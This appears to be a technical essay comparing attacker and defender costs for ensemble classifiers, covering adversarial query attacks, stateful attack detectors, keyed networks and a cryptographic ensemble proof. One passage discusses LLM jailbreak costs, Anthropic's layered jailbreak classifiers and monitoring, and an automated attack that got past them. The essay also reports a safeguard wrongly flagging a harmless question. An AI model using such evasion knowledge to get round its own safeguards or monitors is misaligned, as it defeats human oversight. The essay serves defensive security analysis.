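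Iijima and colleagues do not state how many queries they allowed Square Attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, allows it a single run of 5,000 queries per image. If Iijima and colleagues kept that setting, Square Attack fooled the fixed ensembles on about 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and more than 90% of the ImageNet images with at most 5,000 queries per image.

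Random selection had a much bigger effect than the keys. It makes the same image score differently from one query to the next, which makes it harder for Square Attack to detect whether a change helped. The gain may not survive an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. The random ensemble of four also beat the best entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 76.29% robust accuracy against 71.07% on CIFAR-10 under all four attacks. That comparison favors the ensemble, because the leaderboard tests each entry against attackers who have the entire model, while the attackers here lacked the keys.

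Leaking the keys does weaken the random ensemble. Iijima and colleagues gave an attacker some of its four keys and reran one of the gradient attacks. Robust accuracy was 98.22% with no keys leaked, 95.65% with one, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. The system averages three or four members at a time, so the others can outweigh one fooled member. Two fooled members make up between a third and two thirds of the average, which was usually enough to change the answer.

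Revealing one member to an attacker can do far more damage when the members are alike. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tested an earlier image defence that also has four members. In one version, an attacker who knew a single member could cut the ensemble's accuracy to 20.33%, and one who knew all four could cut it to 1.7%. A version with less similar members resisted attacks better when the attacker aimed for one particular wrong label.

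Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied ensembles whose members each see a differently transformed image, such as a flipped or rotated one. Adversarial examples made for one member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average, and adding members alone did not make the ensemble more robust. Flipping an image keeps neighbouring pixels together, whereas shuffling 768 numbers separates neighbouring values, which may be why the members with keys had so much less in common.

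### Malware and intrusion detectors

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested attacks on detectors for malware, spam and network intrusions rather than image classifiers. It compared single models with ensembles of neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, and ensembles that combined the two. Its most detailed results are for CICIDS2017, a dataset of recorded network traffic.

Two of the query attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, use only the detector's decision and move along the boundary towards the original input. A third, ZOO, uses scores to estimate slopes. The table shows the percentage of attempts that got past each detector.

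| Detector | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single neural networks (four types) | 2–3 | 62–66 | 68–78 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39 | 58 | 66 |
| Single decision tree | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Random forest | 14 | 98 | 98 |
| XGBoost (trees trained in sequence) | 22 | 88 | 98 |
| Tree ensemble | 51 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Mixed ensemble | 50 | 97 | 97 |

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump succeeded at least 96% of the time against the tree ensemble and the mixed ensemble. Only the ensemble of neural networks was harder to attack, and its advantage over single networks was modest. HopSkipJump succeeded against it 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the strongest single network and 78% for the weakest.

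ZOO was much weaker against the tree ensemble, succeeding 51% of the time. Tree models give the same score across whole regions and then jump, so a small change to the input often gives ZOO no slope to measure. Even so, the ensemble did worse than a random forest, also made of trees, which ZOO beat only 14% of the time. Combining neural networks also raised ZOO's success rate to 39%, from 2% to 3% against the single networks. The three other query attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, which also use scores, succeeded 54% to 69% of the time against the three ensembles.

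Hiding the inside of the neural-network ensemble made it harder to attack in these tests. With full disclosure, the best gradient attack succeeded 98% of the time, while the best score-based query attack, limited to changes of the same size, succeeded 63% of the time. So a query attacker may not need to know what is inside, but may still do better with that knowledge. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, and the two label-only attacks already succeeded against them almost every time, so secrecy could add little protection.

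Training the detectors on adversarial examples helped more than combining models. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 95% of attacks failed after this training, for ensembles and single models alike, with hardly any loss on ordinary data. But the gain depended on training against the right kind of attack and often did not carry over to other kinds.

### Do extra members lengthen the search?

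Neither Iijima and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how the number of queries grows with the number of members. Both report the success rate at one fixed setting. Iijima and colleagues ran Square Attack with its budget fixed in advance, while Zhang and colleagues capped the size of the change and gave no query count. Attacks on ensembles of four and five members could both succeed 98% of the time even if one took 300 queries on average and the other 3,000.

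Zimmer and Karame (2025) report the closest recent measurement in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They trained image classifiers for CIFAR-10, combined one, three, five or seven of them by averaging, and ran Square Attack with only 500 queries per image, as well as a transfer attack that used ten surrogates. They trained the members either all on the full training set or each on a non-overlapping part of it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at their default training settings.

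| Members | Square Attack, same data | Transfer attack, same data | Square Attack, separate data | Transfer attack, separate data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26 | 0 | n/a | n/a |
| 3 | 37 | 0 | 48 | 7 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 | 41 | 63 |

With the same data, going from one member to three added 11 points against query attacks, going to five added three more, and the last two members added nothing. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gains to smoothing. Averaging evens out the members' irregularities, and an attacker generally needs a larger change to fool a smoother model.

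Training the members on separate data made them much less alike, and robust accuracy against the transfer attack rose from 7% with three members to 63% with seven. Over the same range, robust accuracy against Square Attack fell from 48% to 41%. Part of that fall comes from weaker members, since each had less data to learn from and accuracy without any attack dropped from 92% to 86%. In these tests, making members less alike helped mainly against attackers who rely on surrogates, and hiding the members hinders the same attackers.

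If every query had the same chance of success on every image, a 26% survival rate after 500 queries would mean that a success takes about 370 queries on average, and a 40% rate would mean about 550. An attacker would then need roughly 50% more queries against seven members than against one. The true figure could be well above or below this, because real attacks fool some images quickly and never fool others. Some of the gain may also come from images that no longer have an adversarial example within the limit, where extra queries would not help.

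Some evidence suggests that the search does get longer. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021), which studied a privacy attack that relies on HopSkipJump, found that HopSkipJump became less effective at finding adversarial examples within a set number of steps as the ensemble grew. The researchers had limited time and computing power and warned that more steps or a stronger attack might change the result. A proper test would raise the cap to tens of thousands of queries, run the attack on ensembles of every size, and compare query counts on the images that all the ensembles eventually get wrong.

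## Who pays more when members are added?

Going by Zimmer and Karame's figures, an attacker seems to need very roughly 50% more queries to fool seven members than to fool one. The operator has to run all seven members on every request, which takes seven times as much computing as running one.

### The two bills

Suppose that an ensemble has M members, that running one member on one input costs c, and that the system handles N honest requests a day. On one of those days an attacker sends it Q queries. The defender pays

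M × c × (N + Q),

while the attacker pays only for sending Q queries. Let c be $0.0002, N a million and Q 5,000.

| Members | Defender's cost for honest traffic, per day | Defender's cost for the attack | Queries the attacker sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 | $1 | 5,000 |
| 3 | $600 | $3 | 5,000 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $5 | 5,000 |

The last column assumes that extra members don't lengthen the search. This slightly understates the ensemble's benefit, though query attacks broke fixed ensembles of four and five members about as easily as they broke single models. With the 50% estimate, the attacker would need 5,000 queries against one member and 7,500 against seven, while the defender's bill for honest traffic would rise from $200 to $1,400.

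Four extra members cost the defender $800 a day, or $292,000 a year, even if nobody attacks. Honest users' queries account for nearly all of this. It would take 200 attacks a day for the attackers' queries to cost the defender as much as ordinary traffic.

Whether the extra members are worth buying also depends on what a successful attack would cost the operator, which could be a million dollars or nothing. The growth rates are more informative than these totals. The defender's bill grows in proportion to M, while the attacker's query count grows slowly or not at all.

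When an attacker queries the ensemble, the defender does most of the computing, because each query makes the defender run every member. An attacker with full disclosure has to run the members on their own machines, so their costs grow in proportion to the number of members, M. But if each attack step costs three times as much as an ordinary run, a 100-step attack would cost only about $0.06 against one member and $0.30 against five.

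### Why a cipher can publish everything

Strengthening a cipher also adds work for the defender, but it adds far more for the attacker. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that scrambles each 128-bit block of data in a series of similar rounds that mix in the key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. The defender therefore runs 40% more rounds with AES-256 than with AES-128, while an attacker who tries every key has 2¹²⁸ times as many to search.

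The longer key makes a full search harder, and the extra rounds help to prevent shortcuts. Researchers published shortcuts for all three versions of AES in 2011, but these were only three to five times faster than a full search. On average, each of the 128 extra bits doubles the attacker's work and adds about 0.3% to the defender's.

Zimmer and Karame's figures imply that each added member raises the number of queries an attacker needs by about 7%. At that rate, an operator would need about 11 members, and 11 times the bill, to double the attacker's queries. Even this is generous, because the gains in their tests stopped after five members. If members worked like key bits, each new one would double the number of queries. Five members would then raise a 5,000-query attack to 80,000 queries, and 20 members would raise it to 2.6 billion for a daily bill of $4,000, which most operators with something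 valuable to protect would accept.

A cipher's designers can publish everything about it because breaking it takes far more work than using it. NIST asked the public for candidate ciphers in 1997, chose Rijndael in 2000, printed the full specification with worked examples, and committed to re-evaluating the standard every five years. Someone who has read the specification still faces an almost complete search of the possible keys.

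An ensemble has no such gap. If its operator publishes the members' parameters, the attacker can find an adversarial example offline for $0.30 and send the target a single query. Keeping the parameters secret forces the attacker to send perhaps 5,000 queries instead, so secrecy adds some security, but about as much for one member as for five.

### Charging for queries

The attacker in this model sends queries for free, but many services charge for them. A price of $0.001 per request would cover the cost of running all five members, passing the operator's extra cost on to customers. Honest customers would bear most of it, paying $1,000 a day in total. The attacker would pay $5, compared with $1 if the price covered only one member. A website that screens its users' posts usually can't charge those users.

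Attackers of AI models do spend real money, and the amount varies widely by model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as a way of packaging requests that gets a model to help with more than 75% of the harmful test requests in at least one area, such as cyberattacks. In July 2026 it cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those two. By their estimate, costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the models.

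The four models differ in training as well as filters, so the comparison doesn't show which safeguards made the difference. Still, adding four members and raising the price to match would only make the attacker pay five times as much.

### Making blocked queries expensive

Attackers may lose more than money when they send a query. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a spammer, who has to send a real email to test each version of a message and may ruin an account by doing so. The paper's attack used the answers so far to predict which change was most likely to work next. Against a small neural network that filtered spam, it needed 16 queries on average at one setting, compared with more than 400 for random guessing.

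Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers had been counting the wrong thing. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photos attracts no attention, but someone who uploads a few that the filter blocks may lose the account. They wrote the attacker's cost as

Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a query that the filter blocks.

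Existing attacks do badly by this measure. The table gives the median number of queries four of them needed to find a small change to an ImageNet photo that fooled a standard classifier. A query counts as blocked if the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

| Attack | Total queries | Blocked queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
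| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to get blocked less often. When an attack locates the boundary by halving the range, about half of its queries land on the blocked side. An attacker can instead start from the harmless end and move in small steps until the first block. With a thousand steps this may take up to a thousand queries, but only one of them gets blocked. (The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it, when you have few eggs to spare.)

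The new attacks had 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer queries blocked, but some sent many more harmless queries. For the type of attack in the table, the stealthiest versions sent 350 to 1,420 times more harmless queries than the originals. A milder version of OPT had about four times fewer queries blocked and sent about five times more harmless ones.

Suppose that half of the 5,000 queries in the earlier example get blocked, that every query costs the attacker $0.001, and that each block costs another $1. The attack now costs $2,505 instead of $5. With the milder kind of stealth, 625 queries get blocked and 12,500 don't, so the attack costs about $638, which is still more than a hundred times the original cost.

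A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is realistic. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that one account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more harmless queries than blocked ones. They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images, allowing visible changes of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The existing attack RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Their stealthier version needed 311, of which it flagged 79. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. On a platform with that rule, the older attack would use up 25 accounts and the newer one 12.

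Blocked queries can therefore make an attack expensive, but the expense comes from the operator's account policy and depends little on M. An operator who runs a single model and bans people quickly imposes nearly all of it. Extra members add to it only if they make the filter block more of the attacker's queries, which depends on the voting rule.

### Stricter voting rules

If the operator of the five-member content filter blocked a post on two votes instead of three, an attacker would have to fool four members. If one vote were enough, the attacker would have to fool all five. The table shows what these rules would cost the operator, again assuming independent errors at a rate of 10% per member. It also assumes that each wrongly blocked post costs $0.10 in appeals and support.

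| Votes needed to block | Members an attacker must fool | Harmless posts blocked per million | Cost of wrong blocks per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8,560 | $856 |
| 2 | 4 | 81,460 | $8,146 |
| 1 | 5 | 409,510 | $40,951 |

Running the five members costs $1,000 a day in every row. Requiring two votes instead of three adds about $7,300 a day in wrong blocks, far more than the members cost to run.

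The operator could soften this by letting the filter abstain. Suppose it decides only when at least four members agree and sends every other post to a human reviewer. An attacker who wants to avoid a reviewer must then fool four members, and honest users are spared most of the wrong blocks, with only 460 harmless posts per million still blocked. But the filter also holds back 81,000 harmless posts for review, which costs $8,100 a day at $0.10 each and leaves the operator's bill almost unchanged.

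How much a stricter rule lengthens the attacker's search depends on how alike the members are. If anything that fools three members also fools the other two, the search takes just as long as before, and the operator has inconvenienced its users without slowing the attacker. If the members fail on different inputs, an attacker may need many more queries, or may find that no small change fools all of them.

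Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example of a strict AI service. Anthropic deliberately made the model's safeguards cautious, knowing that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the US think tank CNAS. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer.

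### Screening cheaply first

The defender's bill grows in proportion to M only if every member runs on every request. Most requests are plainly harmless, so a cheap first stage can screen everything and pass on only the suspicious ones. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second stage costs c₂, and a share e of requests goes on to it, the average cost per request is

c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic uses this arrangement in its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. The first generation increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and Anthropic says the second, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds roughly 1%.

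In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced a pair of classifiers, which checked requests and responses separately, with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. Attackers had got past the old pair by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model answer in code. The new classifier cost 50% more to run, and testers found serious holes in it about half as often.

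Then they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average request therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute of a large classifier's run, 77% of it in the first stage. Together with a more efficient large classifier and other engineering improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. For a medium-sized model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion a small separate classifier needs. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the large classifier.

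The table compares the four systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons, and a "serious hole" is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Testers' queries | Serious holes | Queries per hole | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
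| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

From the first row to the last, the defender's cost fell by 96% and the testers needed nearly four times as many queries per hole. Adding members to a majority vote instead multiplies the defender's cost and barely changes the attacker's. The query figures are imprecise. The last is based on a single hole, and chance alone could easily have produced none or three. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the test rules changed along the way.

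The final system is an ensemble. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the system combines the scores of its two members as

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

In tests on a fixed set of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe and one external classifier together stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did, although the probe added almost no compute and the second classifier added far more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, and a second member helps more when it works differently from the first.

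For the content filter, a nearly free screen that sent only 5.5% of the million honest requests to the five members would cut the cost of running them from $1,000 a day to $55. Running one member on every request, whether a fixed one or one chosen at random each time, would cost $200 a day. The screen would send an attacker's queries to all five members more often than honest requests, but that would cost the operator at most $5 per attack.

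The weakness of this arrangement is that an input the screen clears never reaches the other members. If the screen misses 2% of attacks and the members miss 5% of those they receive, the whole system misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. The operator therefore wants a screen that flags inputs readily, since a false alarm at that stage uses a little extra computing and the user never notices it.

Anthropic has since added another layer that takes little compute. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response, reusing the conversation's computations, which are still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The assessments feed into monitoring,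 so a false alarm doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues published the system's structure, the share of traffic it escalates and the weights in its final score, so the voting rule is public. Outsiders still can't practise on an exact copy, because Claude's parameters are private and the probe works only on numbers from inside Claude.

### Spotting the search

An attacker without a copy of the system has to practise on the real one, and that leaves traces. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that took 660,000 queries to defeat Constitutional Classifiers and raised so many flags that many providers would have banned the accounts. A defender can look for such traces across many queries, and the work this takes doesn't depend on the number of members.

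*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind for images. It relies on the fact that a query attack has to send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. The system rounds off an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips, and turns each strip into a short code called a hash. It keeps a selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares too many hashes with an earlier one, the system treats it as part of an attack. Making a fingerprint takes one pass over the image, and lookup time doesn't grow with the number of stored images.

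Li and colleagues assumed that attackers own many accounts, so their system compared each query with everyone's earlier queries. The attacks normally take thousands of queries, but the system detected them after two to six, except for Boundary Attack, which it detected after just under 40 on average. When the system rejected every query it detected, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) showed that adapting attacks to the detector could raise their success rate against Blacklight and similar systems from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to comparing each new query with individual earlier queries, which attackers can work around and which also produces false alarms.

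Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that such detectors face a basic trade-off. In their simplest model, the detector flags a query only if its fingerprint exactly matches an earlier one. Let m be the chance that the attacker's change gives the image a new fingerprint, and f the rate of false alarms on ordinary images. Then

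detection rate ≤ 1 − m × (1 − f).

If the attacker's changes are large enough to make m 90%, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 10.9% of the attacker's queries. Raising the false alarm rate to 20% raises that limit only to 28%. In tests of Blacklight and a similar detector on up to a million images, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and larger changes made the trade-off worse.

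*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by adding a second kind of evidence. A detector like Blacklight may mistake a security camera's many similar frames for an attack. But an attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores for the attacker's images follow a pattern over time that the scores for the camera's frames don't. The paper's detector first collects runs of similar queries, then checks their scores for this pattern. It caught up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false positives, while an earlier detector caught 97% with 42% false positives. The new detector also withstood the adaptive attack that had beaten Blacklight.

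Six per cent is still high, because a service with a million honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to 60,000 of them if the rate carried over to ordinary traffic. Three years before Feng's result, the Blacklight paper had also reported that Blacklight resisted attackers who knew how it worked.

The new detector depends on one secret, the random numbers it uses to decide how to round off the images. Hiding them is meant to stop attackers from crafting queries that evade fingerprint matching. The numbers are much more like a key than a list of members is, since the operator could draw new ones whenever it clears its store of past queries.

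AI companies now watch for patterns across requests as well. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the customer's conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) covers companies that collect a model's answers on a huge scale, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, to copy its abilities. Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new methods cut the data these companies collect by around 90% to 99%.

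## Can random choices inside the ensemble serve as a key?

A designer who can't hide the members or the voting rule may still be able to hide a random choice. The choice can be a fixed secret, which the designer picks once, at training or deployment, and keeps while the system runs. The pixel-shuffling keys in Iijima and colleagues' ensemble are an example. The choice can also be fresh randomness, which the system generates for every query. For instance, the content filter could pick one of its five members at random for each post and let that member decide.

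Fresh randomness satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle as long as its distribution is public. The operator can publish all five members and announce that each has a one-in-five chance of judging any post, and readers still can't tell which member will judge the next one. The system makes the draw after the post arrives, uses it once and discards it, so nobody can leak it in advance or learn it from earlier answers, and it is easy to replace. A fixed secret is harder to protect because every answer depends on the same hidden choice.

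Choosing one of five members at random gives a key of only about 2.3 bits, and an attacker doesn't have to guess it if one input fools all five.

### Keys built into a network

Several researchers have built fixed secrets into classifiers and called them keys. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffled the pixels of every image into the same secret order and trained an ordinary network on the shuffled images. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knew everything except this order. Their images had 784 pixels, so the key was about 6,400 bits long.

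In Taran and colleagues' tests, the attacker made adversarial examples against a network without a key and tried them on the network with one. On handwritten digits, the ordinary network misclassified 92% to 100% of these examples, and the keyed network misclassified 9% to 18%. On pictures of clothing, the error was 61% to 100% without the key and 12% to 28% with it. The key raised the error on unaltered images by 0.4 to 4 percentage points. All of these attacks follow gradients, and they left attacks that don't to future work.

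Shuffling a whole image destroys too much of a more complicated photo, so AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scrambled pixels only within small blocks. Their best version classified 92.30% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 91.48% under a gradient attack. They assumed, however, that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key, so the attackers in their query tests had to use their own keys. This assumption excludes the most important attack, since ordinary queries were enough to defeat Iijima and colleagues' single keyed model. AprilPyone and Kiya also describe their key as easy to replace, although replacing it requires retraining the model.

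*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) puts the key inside the network. During training, the designer penalises the network whenever a formula applied to its internal values exceeds a limit. One network might have to keep 2x² + 3x + 5 below 6, while another of the same design might get a different formula. An adversarial example made for one network tends to push the other over its limit, which sets off an alarm. The key also seeds random scaling factors inside each network, so that attacks transfer less well between networks. The defence adds between 0.6% and 7.5% to the computation.

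The protection was uneven. In a test on CIFAR-10, a gradient attack cut accuracy to about 7% on the network the attacker had studied. A second network with a different key still classified 61% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 94% of unaltered images, but its alarm went off for only 0.3% of the attacked images. Similar keys could also share weaknesses. Examples made for a network with the formula 2x² + 4x + 5 worked almost as well on one with 2x² + 3x + 5, though not the other way round. An attacker could therefore benefit from having a similar key, whereas a cipher key that is wrong by even one bit is useless.

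Shumailov and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs and concede the main limit, which is that someone who gets hold of a protected system can build adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs. The key is meant to stop those examples from working on systems with different keys. Their example is a company that sells the same vision system in cheap home cameras and in bank cameras. Without separate keys, a burglar could buy the home camera, find an adversarial example and use it at the bank. A fixed secret is sensible for this purpose because the burglar can't easily send thousands of queries to a camera in a vault. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for mass-market devices, since training a network for every unit sold would cost too much.

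*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020) proposes a defense that combines keys with an ensemble. The defense runs several classifiers, each with its own secret disturbance of the input, and adds up their scores. According to the paper, this burdens the attacker more than the defender, because an attacker must fool several classifiers at once. But the defender has to run them all, and under the paper's assumptions an attacker can keep testing examples and watching the answers.

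### An ensemble with a security proof

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, went further than these designs by trying to prove that their ensemble was secure. Its secret is a table of random signs with one row per class and one column per member. Here is one possible draw for four classes and six members.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
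| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| Dog | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| Frog | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| Truck | − | + | + | − | + | − |

Each member learns to tell the plus classes in its column from the minus classes. Member 1 separates cats and dogs from frogs and trucks, while member 2 separates dogs and trucks from cats and frogs. To classify a new image, the system runs all six members and finds the row closest to their signs. Suppose the members return + − + + − +. That differs from the cat row in one place, from the dog and frog rows in three places each, and from the truck row in five, so the system chooses "cat".

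With M members and a threshold r, the system answers only if fewer than M × r signs disagree with the best row. Otherwise it abstains. If r is 0.25 in this example, the limit is 1.5 signs, so one disagreement is acceptable. If the attacker now flips member 2 as well, the answers are two signs away from both "cat" and "dog", and the system abstains. An abstention counts as a win for the defender, so the attacker has to land close enough to another class's row for the system to answer.

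This gets difficult in a large ensemble. With 500 members and r = 0.05, two random rows differ in about 250 places. The original image is within 25 signs of its own row, and the adversarial one must be within 25 signs of the target's row. The attacker therefore has to flip at least about 200 members without knowing which ones to flip.

The proof rests on an assumption about a single member. Suppose an attacker wants a particular image of a cat to be classified as a dog and must choose the change to the image before the designer draws the signs. The attacker may assume that cat is plus and dog is minus, but every other class falls on a random side. The assumption is that any such change fails to flip the member with some probability δ, which shrinks more slowly than any power of the number of classes. Shi and colleagues don't prove this. As is common in cryptography, they argue instead that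 the assumption is easier to test than the security of the whole ensemble.

From there, the argument has three steps.

1. An attacker facing one unknown member can build the other M − 1 members at home, since the training data and training method are public. A successful attack on the ensemble would therefore also give an attack on the single member.
2. In about half the columns, cat and dog have the same sign, and the proof simply grants these to the attacker. In the other half, the attacker has to flip the member and fails at least a share δ of the time. On average, at least M × δ/2 signs will then disagree with the dog row, while the attacker needs fewer than M × r.
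3. If r is below δ/2, a standard inequality for independent events (Hoeffding's) limits the chance of such a lucky result. The paper gives the attacker's chance of success, ε, as

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With M = 500, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the attacker can expect at least 75 disagreements but must have fewer than 25 to succeed. The exponent is −2 × 500 × 0.1² = −10, so the chance of success is at most about 0.000045, or one in 22,000.

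That bound leaves out a factor. Step 3 covers a single target class, but an attacker who only wants some wrong answer can aim at any of the other N − 1 classes. The proof includes this factor at first and then drops it from the final formula. With the factor restored,

ε < (N − 1) × exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The bound rises to about 0.0004, or one in 2,400, for ten classes and to 4.5% for 1,000 classes. With 1,000 classes, the designer would need about 345 more members to get back to the original figure. The correction is manageable because the factor grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the exponential term shrinks with every added member.

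The proof has a more serious gap in how it handles the attacker's queries. Step 1 works only if no answer depends on the vote of any single member. The proof estimates the chance of such a deciding vote by treating every pattern of plus and minus answers as equally likely, which gives about 2⁻³⁵⁵ per query in this example. But under that assumption the ensemble would abstain on practically every image, whereas on real images the answers cluster around one class's row. If each member disagrees with that row 5% of the time, which puts the image right at the threshold, any given member casts the deciding vote about 8% of the time. An attacker can look for such images in advance using members they build themselves. The bound therefore holds against an attacker who sends no queries, but needs a better argument against one who does.

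Even taken at face value, the theorem covers only queries that the attacker fixes in advance and sends in one batch, not queries chosen after seeing earlier answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their model leaves out attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries. Square Attack and HopSkipJump both work that way.

### What the tests of the construction found

Shi and colleagues tested the security assumption on CIFAR-10. They trained 40 random members, made adversarial examples with two gradient attacks on a standard network, and measured how often each example flipped a member that put the two classes on opposite sides. Only about half the members do this, so each estimate uses roughly 20 of them.

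For most pairs of classes, the attack failed often enough to support the assumption, but turning images of other classes into frogs worked much better. The researchers suspect that frogs look so different from the other nine classes that each network builds something like a frog detector, even when the random signs group frogs with trucks or cats. A change that makes an image look more like a frog then flips nearly every member that puts frogs on the opposite side from the image's original class. If δ for frogs were 0.08, then δ/2 would be 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

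The designer can't fix this just by lowering r, because r has to stay above the members' ordinary error rate or the system will abstain on too many clean images. Training the members on adversarial examples doesn't suit this scheme well either, since it usually raises that error rate and forces r up.

They also attacked the whole ensemble, using a small two-layer surrogate that they improved over ten rounds of queries and then used to make adversarial examples in a single step. The ensemble did well against this attack at low values of r, with abstentions counted as correct. But a two-layer surrogate and a single step make for a weak attack, so the result is little evidence of how the ensemble would do against a modern query attack.

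With only ten classes, the table of signs also hides less than its size suggests. A 10 × 500 table contains 5,000 random bits, but each column of ten signs can take only 1,024 forms. Reversing every sign in a column gives the same classifier with its outputs swapped, so there are at most 512 different members. If the training method is public and fixed, as Shi and colleagues assume, an attacker with the defender's budget could train all of them. The table would then hide only which members the defender chose from a public pool, and an attacker can often work that out from the ensemble's answers. With 100 classes, there are too many possible members for anyone to train them all.

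The construction improves the cost asymmetry in one respect. Under the bound, every 35 additional members halve the attacker's chance of success, whereas the gains from adding members to an averaging ensemble soon level off. But the starting price is high, since 500 members would cost $100,000 a day at the earlier price per run, compared with $1,000 for the five-member filter.

### Trying again

Fresh randomness avoids leaking a secret over many queries, but an attacker can benefit from submitting the same input again, which doesn't help against a fixed secret.

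Suppose that a system has four members and draws one for each query, and that an attacker has an input that fools one of the four. A single try works 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten tries works is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944,

or about 94%. A system that drew one member at deployment and kept it would also be fooled with a probability of 25%, but in the other 75% of cases the input would fail forever. A majority vote of all four members would never let it through.

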